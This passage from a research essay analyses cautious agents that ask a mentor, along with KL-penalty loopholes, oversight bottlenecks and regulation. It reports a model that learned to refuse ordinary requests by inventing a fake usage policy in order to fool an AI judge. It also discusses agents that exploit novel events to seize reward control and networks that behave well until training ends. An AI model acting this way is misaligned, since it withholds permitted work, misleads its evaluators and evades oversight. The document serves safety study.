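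Demonstrations also take up the mentor's time, possibly more than queries would, because an agent that asks only when its models disagree skips the steps where an answer would teach it nothing. In the restaurant task, an agent needs roughly 140 recommendations to learn a client's preferences, and clients 2 and 3 each need a recommendation on only one step in 16. The mentor would therefore have to work for about 2,240 steps and make about 840 recommendations, 560 of them for client 1. An imitator that asked selectively would need about 420.

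Letting the learner decide when to ask can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations it needs. In tasks that restart after T steps, according to *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, a 2010 method by Syed and Schapire needs a number of demonstrations that grows as T³/ε to reach an error rate of ε. In 2014, Judah and colleagues used this approach to reduce the growth to T × log(T³/ε). With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the number of demonstrations falls from 100 million to about 1,800.

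An agent that stops asking once its training ends takes a further risk, because one error can lead it into situations that the mentor never demonstrated, where it may make more. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that if an agent errs on a fraction ε of the steps in situations the mentor gets into, its errors over a task of T steps can add up to about T²ε, rather than Tε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that means up to 10 errors instead of 0.1. In an environment with traps, the agent may be unable to recover from even one error, so it still needs to be able to ask.

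### Making the agent less cautious

Designers can also shrink the plausible set by raising α for the imitator or lowering β for the pessimistic agent. The imitator then finds fewer disagreements to ask about, and the pessimistic agent rates its own plans more highly.

For the imitator, the upper limit on the number of queries is proportional to 1/α, and the upper limit on the chance of losing the true model is proportional to α. Raising α can reduce the actual number of queries by much less than it reduces the limit. By the rough calculation for the restaurant task, raising α from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁸ would cut the queries only from about 420 to about 240, while the limit on the chance of losing the true model would rise a millionfold, from about five in a billion to 0.5%.

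Lowering β weakens the pessimistic agent's protection against unprecedented events but doesn't affect its guarantee of mentor-level performance, which holds for any β. The table assumes that the true world-model has a prior weight of 0.1 and, as in the earlier estimate, that the agent must ask until a model in which all reward stops at the current step is no longer plausible.

| 1 − β | Steps before the agent can act alone | Limit on failure for an event that takes 10 bits to describe | Limit on failure for an event that takes 20 bits |
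|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | about 1 million | 0.001% | 1% |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 1,000 | 1% | No guarantee |
| 10⁻³ | almost none | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The guarantee disappears first for events with long descriptions, as most catastrophes probably have.

Language models show a similar trade-off. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes models that learned to say "I don't know" because training penalized wrong answers. With moderate penalties, they abstained on 15% to 30% of problems and answered 95% to 99% of the rest correctly, which means 7 to 43 wrong answers per 1,000 problems. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy on the questions a model chose to answer rose from 84% to over 99% as the penalty increased, but the share of all questions it got right fell. Developers could reduce abstentions by lowering the penalty, but they would get more wrong answers.

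### Letting an AI system answer

Cohen and Hutter do not require the mentor to be human, so an AI system could answer the agent's queries. Their safety theorem would still hold, but people could rely on it for safety only as far as they had grounds to trust that AI.

The agent could ask the mentor less often by consulting a model trained on the mentor's past answers instead. But the agent has already learned from those answers, and it is asking because they don't settle what to do. Suppose one plausible model of the mentor gives a dangerous action a probability of 2% and another gives it zero. The cautious imitator would never take the action by itself. A substitute that averaged the two models would choose it on 1% of queries, so consulting the substitute would undo the imitator's caution.

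An AI that knows things the agent doesn't would be more useful. *Honesty over Accuracy* suggests that when one model declines a problem, another model could take it. In an experiment from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), language models were instructed to request an "oracle LLM", described as knowing every correct answer, whenever their confidence in an answer fell below a threshold. A real substitute would make mistakes, and if it had learned from much the same data as the agent, it might make the same ones.

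If the substitute only approves or rejects what the agent proposes, the agent may learn to fool it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to score well with an AI judge that reasoned before scoring. The model learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that the platform's policy ruled out writing text. The same tactic fooled much larger judges that had played no direct part in its training. On a creative-writing test scored by GPT-4.1, the model beat the comparison model about 90% of the time and ranked above several frontier models of 2025. A mentor that chooses the action itself is harder to exploit in this way, because the agent doesn't submit a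 proposal for it to judge.

Designers could also consult several AI systems and act only where they agree. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method for k models, of which at least s are safe, though nobody knows which. The method picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then checks how probable each of the k models considers that output, and accepts it with probability

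(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If the algorithm rejects an output, it tries again, and it abstains after R rejections. With k = 3 and s = 2, it never accepts an output that only one model could have produced. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

In a small test with 30 prompts, one of three image sources secretly encoded a card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would have produced such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never produced one, and with R = 4 it never abstained.

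The method depends on the safe models' overlap, which is how much probability they give to the same outputs. If two safe models out of three overlap by 20%, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9 to the power of R, or about 35% for R = 10. Lowering that limit to 1% takes R = 44, which also raises the limit on risk to 44 times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts, in which case the method would nearly always abstain. It is more promising for yes-or-no decisions. They also note that some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) work on many models at once, which may leave too few safe models to consult.

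### Replacing the mentor with a penalty

The most drastic remedy is to do without queries and rely on a KL penalty to keep the agent close to a base policy that imitates people. For a single choice, the KL divergence is

KL(agent ‖ base) = sum over actions of p(a) × ln(p(a) / b(a)),

where p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and b(a) is the probability under the base policy. The result is in units called nats. If the agent always does something that the base policy does one time in 1,000, the divergence is ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats. Training then maximizes the reward minus a constant times the divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the most popular way to stop a language model from exploiting errors in a learned reward.

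One clear strength of the penalty is that the divergence is infinite for any agent that might take an action that is impossible under the base policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* contrasts this with a limit on total variation distance. That limit would let an agent shift a small amount of probability to the most rewarding action, however bad, even if the base policy perfectly copied a trusted person.

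But the base policy is never a perfect copy of the trusted person. Suppose the person would never delete a certain file, but the base policy gives deletion a probability of one in 1,000 because it has too little data to rule that out. An agent that deletes the file one time in 1,000 incurs no penalty, although its divergence from the person is infinite.

### How a new event gets around the penalty

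Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell prove that an agent can exploit this gap on a large scale when the base policy is a Bayesian average over all computable models of the trusted person. Their Theorem 1 concerns any event E that has never happened before. Once E happens, some plan earns nearly the maximum reward and has only a small divergence from the base policy for the rest of the agent's life, provided that E and the reward are simple to describe. (The limit also depends on how many bits it takes to specify the target reward.)

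The proof pairs each model of the person with a copy that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to the high-reward plan. If the switch takes 50 extra bits to write, each copy has at least 2⁻⁵⁰ of its original's weight. As in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof, nothing that happens before E can change that ratio. So after E, the base policy gives the plan a probability of at least 2⁻⁵⁰. Following the plan forever uses at most 50 × ln 2, or about 35 nats. Over a million steps, that is 0.000035 nats per step.

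In Cohen and Hutter's proof, the copy makes the agent safer because one plausible model that predicts disaster is enough to deter it. An average gives each copy a small weight, and a reward-seeking agent can pick the one that permits its preferred action.

The agent can also wait, imitating the base policy without using any of its allowance until something simple and new happens, then using all of it. This is dangerous if the only way to get nearly maximum reward is to do something terrible, such as seizing control of the system that assigns the reward. The paper argues that this is plausible for a very capable agent but does not prove it.

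More demonstrations hardly help. Their number does not appear in the theorem, and it affects the result only because demonstrations use up simple events, leaving new ones that take longer to describe. Proposition 2 shows that the description length of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, after a million steps the agent could wait for step 10⁷, and after a billion it could wait for step 10¹⁰, which is barely harder to describe. The paper compares this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

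### The silent teacher

In 2024, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, then a nearly state-of-the-art open language model. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Mixtral was also the base policy. The agent had a total allowance of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

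With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then replied with nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and because empty replies are short, many of them fit into one conversation. The first few used much of the agent's allowance, but later ones used little because Mixtral assigned a high probability to the pattern continuing. With 10 nats, the agent used the same trick less reliably.

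With an allowance of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base policy does in only about one conversation in 22,000. According to the paper, real teachers probably fall silent repeatedly less often than that. If so, the agent's behavior was further from that of real people than from the base policy's imitation of them.

When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it rated plain Mixtral better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. When the conversations were twice as long but the allowance was the same, the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent gave them more often. A low average penalty per token is therefore poor evidence that an agent is behaving like its base policy.

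The experiment covered only six agents and one odd reward, and the resulting behavior was rude, not dangerous. It shows that a trained agent can easily steer an imitation into simple behavior that people would rarely show. It does not show an agent waiting for a new event and then seizing its reward, and the paper says the systems it tested were too weak for that.

### Later tests of the penalty

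Later experiments have tested whether the penalty stops a language model from exploiting a flawed reward, with mixed results. The penalty prevented a collapse in the summarization test by Xu and colleagues. But when Liu and colleagues trained a model against a judge that did not reason before scoring, the model exploited the judge in much the same way with no penalty as it did at each of the four strengths they tried.

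The penalty can also hold back a model that is improving. In one test in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had made a model better than its base policy, and a stronger penalty cut its accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The paper concludes that the penalty helps only when the base policy's mix of answers is better than the mix training would otherwise produce. In effect, the penalty can impose the limit on performance that Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids in the coin-flip example.

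Some developers have dropped the penalty where fixed rules can check the answers, as in mathematics. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues say in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that the penalty slows training and may not improve results. They instead trained towards policies whose reward changes little when the model's parameters change slightly, since a sharp peak in reward is often an error. This worked better than the penalty across their tests, but their theory allows that the reward could still be wrong over a wide, flat region. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and recommends correcting the reward. Both approaches may produce better models, but neither ties the agent to what a trusted person would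 do.

### A repair that brings the queries back

Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell propose keeping the penalty but using the cautious imitator as the base policy. The imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does, as long as the true mentor-model is in the plausible set. The ratio p(a)/b(a) is then at least as large as it would be with the mentor as the base policy, so the penalty is at least as strict as one based on a perfect copy of the mentor (Theorem 4). If the mentor would never delete the file, the agent incurs an infinite penalty for any chance of deleting it. The copies that switch to a high-reward plan no longer help the agent, because the imitator uses the lowest plausible probability instead of an average.

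In an extreme case, however, the imitator could give every action a probability of zero. No policy would then have a finite penalty, so the agent must be able to decline to act. The designers can give it zero reward for declining, so that it acts when it can. When it can't, it should ideally ask a human, according to the paper.

The paper acknowledges that this continuing need for human oversight "may be a significant drawback", and lists having to ask among the proposal's main limitations. It offers some reassurance in the theorem that the imitator's cubed query probabilities have a finite sum. But that theorem covers an agent that only imitates, and the paper doesn't extend it to one that also seeks reward. Such an agent might lead itself into unfamiliar situations, where the plausible models disagree, more often than an imitator would.

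Nobody has built the repaired system, because nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator at the scale of a language model. Training several networks and using the lowest probability that any of them assigns might be a start. The paper expresses reluctance to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities.

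## Whether an agent that defers can compete with one that does not

A cautious agent protects people only if somebody chooses to run it. A company that could run an unconstrained agent instead will compare the two on speed, quality of work and computing needs. The loss of speed is mostly easy to calculate, but the other two comparisons depend on the task and on methods that nobody has developed yet.

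### How much speed the asking costs

Suppose a mentor takes one unit of time per step, and an agent working alone is s times as fast, so that each of its steps takes 1/s. If the agent asks on a share q of its steps, those steps take a full unit each and the rest take 1/s. The average step then takes q + (1 − q)/s, so compared with a mentor working alone, the agent is faster by a factor of

1 / (q + (1 − q)/s).

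With s = 100, an agent that asks on 1.5% of steps, as the imitator did in the restaurant task, is about 40 times as fast as its mentor, while one that asks on 10% of steps is about 9 times as fast.

| Share of steps on which the agent asks | Gain if s = 10 | Gain if s = 100 | Gain if s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
| 1.5% | 8.8 | 40 | 63 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

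The gain can never exceed 1/q, however fast the agent is, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. To keep at least half its speed, an agent can ask on no more than one step in s − 1, which is one in 99 if s = 100 and one in 999 if s = 1,000. The same query rate therefore takes away a larger share of an agent's speed as AI gets faster. Cohen and Hutter's agent would eventually approach full speed, because its query probability goes to zero, but their proof does not establish when, and a rival could take all the customers before then.

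The formula assumes that the mentor answers at once. If the mentor needs ten units of time to reach the screen and understand the problem, each query takes 11 units. Asking on 1.5% of steps then leaves the agent less than six times as fast as the mentor, and asking on 10% makes it slower than the mentor working alone.

Adding more agents doesn't raise the limit. A mentor who only answers queries can answer one per unit of time, and each answer supports 1/q steps on average. At q = 1.5%, the whole group completes 67 steps per unit of time, while a single agent that never asks completes 100. The limit matters most when one person oversees a team of agents. If a researcher had 40 agents, each 100 times as fast as the researcher, the researcher could choose at most one step in 4,000, and the restaurant imitator asked 60 times as often as that.

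*Human in the counterfactual loop* proposes a way to keep nearly all the speed. Whenever the system needs a person's opinion, it predicts what the person would say and acts on that prediction. It consults the person on only a small random sample of these decisions, perhaps one in 100,000, and the real answer can arrive long afterwards. One person could then oversee thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that the random choice matters because a system that cannot tell which decisions a person will review should do as well on the unreviewed decisions as on the reviewed ones.

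That reassurance applies only to typical decisions. If one rare decision is fatal, the person will almost certainly not review it, and a late review would not help. The scheme also relies on predicting the mentor in the same cases where a cautious agent would ask because its predictions disagree.

### When every agent asks at once

Queries that arrive together can cause long waits even when mentors have enough capacity on average. Suppose 1,000 agents each send a query about once every 1,000 minutes, and ten mentors can each answer one query a minute. If the queries are spread out, about one arrives each minute and a mentor is nearly always free. If a single event puzzles all the agents at once, the last of them waits 100 minutes for an answer.

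Something like this happened to Waymo's self-driving taxis in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, but requests spiked, and the resulting delays added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park so that the cars could return to their depots in waves.

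Stopping is usually the safe choice for one car, but it may not be when a whole fleet stops. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. The power cut had also knocked out cellular networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of cars could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire.

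The theorems leave out this danger because nothing happens in them between the agent's query and the mentor's action. Kosoy's original proposal of the voting rule for asking less often assumed, among other things, that asking can never make a safe course of action unsafe, but Kosoy added that this "can and should be questioned". Christiano questioned it in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, asking whether all the aligned systems might block at the same time.

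Kosoy replied that people could start with a single AI project that researched how to organize the world, instead of overseeing trillions of robots, and that this project would find a better solution than people could. Queries would not pile up while there was only one project. But the reply rests on a judgement about how people will introduce AI, and Waymo's fleet is evidence that companies deploy many similar systems without waiting for such a project.

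Agents built from the same model are especially likely to be unsure at the same time. A thousand human drivers would have had different doubts about the dark signals. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems with the same learned parameters, data and training may produce more correlated outputs than people would.

Waymo's remedy also suggests that commercial pressure will favor agents that ask for help less often. According to Smart Cities Dive, a fleet-wide update would let the cars cross such intersections "more decisively", presumably with fewer requests.

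### New results and new effects

The speed figures assume that each of the agent's steps is worth the same as one of the mentor's. Cohen and Hutter's agent may do better than the mentor step for step, but its pessimism makes it less likely to be the first to do something. This would probably matter little in bookkeeping or translating contracts, because customers want familiar work done quickly and with few mistakes.

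Whether an agent can outperform its mentor could matter a great deal in research. A mathematician who had already failed to prove a theorem would have little use for an agent that could never do more than its mentor.

But a new proof is an unprecedented result whose immediate effects on the world are ordinary. A computer stores another file, and some mathematicians read it. Running a power grid in a way nobody has tried has an unprecedented effect, even if every calculation behind it is routine. Many of the most valuable things an AI could produce, such as proofs, designs and programs, are results that need not affect the world much until somebody uses them.

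Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem does not distinguish between catastrophes and useful new results. Under their definition, "Somebody has just written a correct proof of this theorem" is an event like any other, and the agent has a copy of the true world-model in which all reward stops when it happens. Whether that copy is certain to be in the plausible set depends on how many bits the event takes to describe. If 1 − β is 10⁻⁹ and the true model has nearly all the weight, the copy is certain to be in the set only if the description takes fewer than about 30 bits. Stating a research problem from scratch would take more than that, so the agent might be free to solve it. But describing a catastrophe would also take more, and a β high enough to cover every 100-bit catastrophe would also cover every theorem that takes 100 bits to state.

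Designers would have to set this boundary themselves by limiting what the agent can do. Suppose its only actions are to send characters to a proof checker on an isolated computer. As long as the isolation holds, no proof can do much harm, so the designers could accept a much lower β. The rule against actions that the mentor would never take would not rule out any of these actions, because a mentor who is a mathematician has some chance of typing any character next.

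This division of labor can extend beyond mathematics. An agent could design a drug and leave doctors to decide whether anyone should take it. The agent then only has to produce the new design, and the doctors cause any new effect on patients. But the doctors also have to judge the design, and few fields have a way to check work that is as reliable as a proof checker. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* raises this problem for AI safety research, which may involve arguments that humans cannot evaluate.

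A pessimistic agent would probably fall furthest behind on tasks where it must cause something new to happen before a person has time to consider it, such as stopping an unfamiliar kind of attack on a computer network. This is a judgement based on how the agent works, since nobody has compared a capable pessimistic agent with an unconstrained one on such tasks.

### The cost of running many hypotheses

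An agent that defers could be held back more by the computing it needs than by the demands on its mentor's time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator can have up to 1/α models in its plausible set, so with α = 0.01 it might have to run 100 models for every decision. If each were the size of a leading language model, the same computers could run 100 agents that never deferred. Christiano feared a far larger multiple, because the agent might have to check every serious alternative to the true model.

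A Bayesian learner already does part of this computation. It has to consider many hypotheses to find a good one, so keeping the next-best ones takes little extra work. A neural network usually learns by gradually improving one model, so it has no others to keep. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger argued that developers would rather use their computing power, however much they had, on this kind of efficient search than on something close to true Bayesian reasoning.

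Kosoy thought an efficient algorithm could probably weigh several plausible hypotheses without running them all. Kosoy's example was a treacherous model, which is an efficient program yet somehow takes account of two hypotheses, itself and the world it is attacking. Christiano answered that such a model only has to cover a short list of hypotheses, whereas a safe agent has to search broadly enough to find every serious possibility, and asked whether anyone knew how to write such an algorithm. Kosoy had several ideas but was "still nowhere near the solution".

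One of these ideas was to train a population of networks from different random starting points and check how well they agree. Ten networks would take about ten times as much computation as one, and their errors might not be independent. If each network independently missed 10% of dangers, all ten would miss only one danger in ten billion. But if their shared training made them all miss the same 5% of dangers, adding more networks would never reduce the failure rate below 5%. Hubinger pointed to evidence that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and expected the similarity to increase as networks grow. Cohen agreed that their errors might be correlated and claimed to have solved the problem only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

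Kosoy also suggested training a single network to recognize when it is uncertain, which would add little to the computation needed to run it. The network would train on a huge variety of artificial worlds. It would receive a positive reward for a prediction that did not greatly overstate the probability of any outcome, a negative reward for one that did, and zero for asking. It could safely make many mistakes during training because they would affect only the artificial worlds.

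Hubinger objected that a competitive system would need text from the internet or contact with the real world, which it could use to work out whether it was still in training. It could then behave well until training ended, and then stop behaving well. Kosoy expected artificial data to be competitive, and thought such data might even teach a network to learn from fewer examples. Nobody had built the systems they were arguing about, but there is a real conflict between making a network useful and keeping it safe, because the data that make it useful could also help it tell when it is safe to misbehave.

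### How competitive a cautious agent has to be

Cohen and Hutter conclude that pessimism is "not crippling to the project of expected reward maximization". Their guarantee of mentor-level performance supports this, but it does not compare the agent with a rival. An agent that only equals its mentor will lose to a rival that is much better than the mentor.

In the online post introducing Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen calls the agent "definitely not tractable", meaning no real computer could run it except on very simple problems. Cohen adds that a safe version may never become particularly superhuman, and that people may never find a practical approximation that keeps the safety results. The agent's intractability is well established, given how many futures it has to consider. The other two claims are judgements, though Cohen has more reason than most to hope they are wrong.

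Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, raised the commercial objection to imitators in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. An imitator cannot do much better than the person it imitates, Shimi wrote, so if any other approach can, there will be "a massive incentive to ditch it". The one solution Shimi saw was iterated distillation and amplification, which means having many imitators work together, training a new model to imitate the group, and repeating. The worry was that the model would drift a little further from the mentor in each round.

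Kosoy replied that extra rounds are like a longer run, so designers could compensate by making the imitator more cautious, with limited downside. Cohen thought the safety bounds would carry over from one round to the next but "would definitely grow". Bounds as loose as those for the restaurant task could not grow much and still be useful.

Speed can also make up for some lack of quality. An imitator that works 40 times as fast as its mentor does in one year what the mentor would do in 40, so it can achieve more in a given time even if each step is no better than the mentor's. Speed helps most with problems that can be solved by sustained work, and least with those that need an idea the mentor would never have.

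Christiano set a higher standard, writing that "without competitiveness we are in trouble anyway on other fronts". He was partly concerned about safety, because a treacherous model might identify the decisions that matter far more than others and make false predictions only about those. He wanted a safe AI to reason well enough to identify the same decisions and take extra care with them. An AI that reasoned less well than the treacherous models it was guarding against would then be unsafe even if it had no commercial rivals. Kosoy was more optimistic that designers could choose a prior that gave such models little advantage.

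### Whether the rival's advantage is real

An unconstrained agent may not last long enough to benefit from its speed. Suppose it takes 100 steps a minute, with a one-in-a-million chance on each step of falling into a trap that ends all further reward. It will last about seven days on average. A cautious agent that takes 40 steps a minute and never falls into a trap will overtake it in average total output after about 15 days. If the chance of a trap is one in a billion per step, the cautious agent will need about 42 years to overtake it.

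The experiment with three exploring agents supports the argument for small artificial environments, because all three ended up in traps while the deferring agent collected more reward than its mentor. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem supports it for agents that explore enough to become optimal in every computable environment. Commercial agents don't explore that much. They start with a great deal of human knowledge about what is dangerous, and their developers usually want them to complete a task, not to try everything. Nobody has good enough measurements of how often they would meet traps to say whether 15 days or 42 years is the better guide.

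Even when the argument holds, it may not persuade the people who choose between the agents, because the rival looks better for the first two weeks in the example. The rival's owners may also expect to sell the company, switch the agent off or copy someone else's precautions before anything goes wrong. Some traps also affect everyone. If an unconstrained agent brought down a power grid, a competitor's cautious agent would lose its electricity too.

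### Changing the rules of the competition

Governments could remove the competitive pressure by banning dangerous agents that do not defer. *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024, argues for this. Cohen, who designed the pessimistic agent with Hutter, wrote it with Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. The paper addresses AI systems that plan over long periods, which have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. Testing is unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable system, so the paper concludes that developers should not be allowed to build one and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to do so. It also proposes mandatory reporting.

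A capable version of the pessimistic agent would also be a long-term planner, so the ban might well cover it. A regulator could make an exception for designs with a proof of safety. But the proof covers an idealized agent that nobody can run, and Cohen worries that the guarantee may not hold for a practical approximation. The regulator would then have neither a proof about the actual system nor a test to rely on.

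A later proposal would be more favorable to agents that defer. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) shares the doubt about testing, because an agent could behave harmlessly until a set date, by which time it would already be in use. If rules depended on how autonomously an agent operated, an agent that regularly handed decisions to a person might face lighter rules, and its owner would get some benefit from its asking. But companies might be tempted to add requests that people approve without reading, so regulators would need to look at what the person actually decides.

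The pressure would return wherever such rules did not apply, and whether governments could agree on them and enforce them is a political judgement. *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (Bengio, 2023) describes coordination as a challenge that would remain even if researchers solved the technical problem.

The rules would also have to last. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* observes that people who avoid the problem must either prevent superintelligent agents from ever being built or eventually find a way to handle them, and that a safe path without the main benefits of superintelligence may fail in the long term if people need those benefits to stay on it. Cautious agents that a society relied on for medicine, research and defense might not have to match the best unconstrained agent, but they would have to be good enough that abandoning them was never worth the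 risk.
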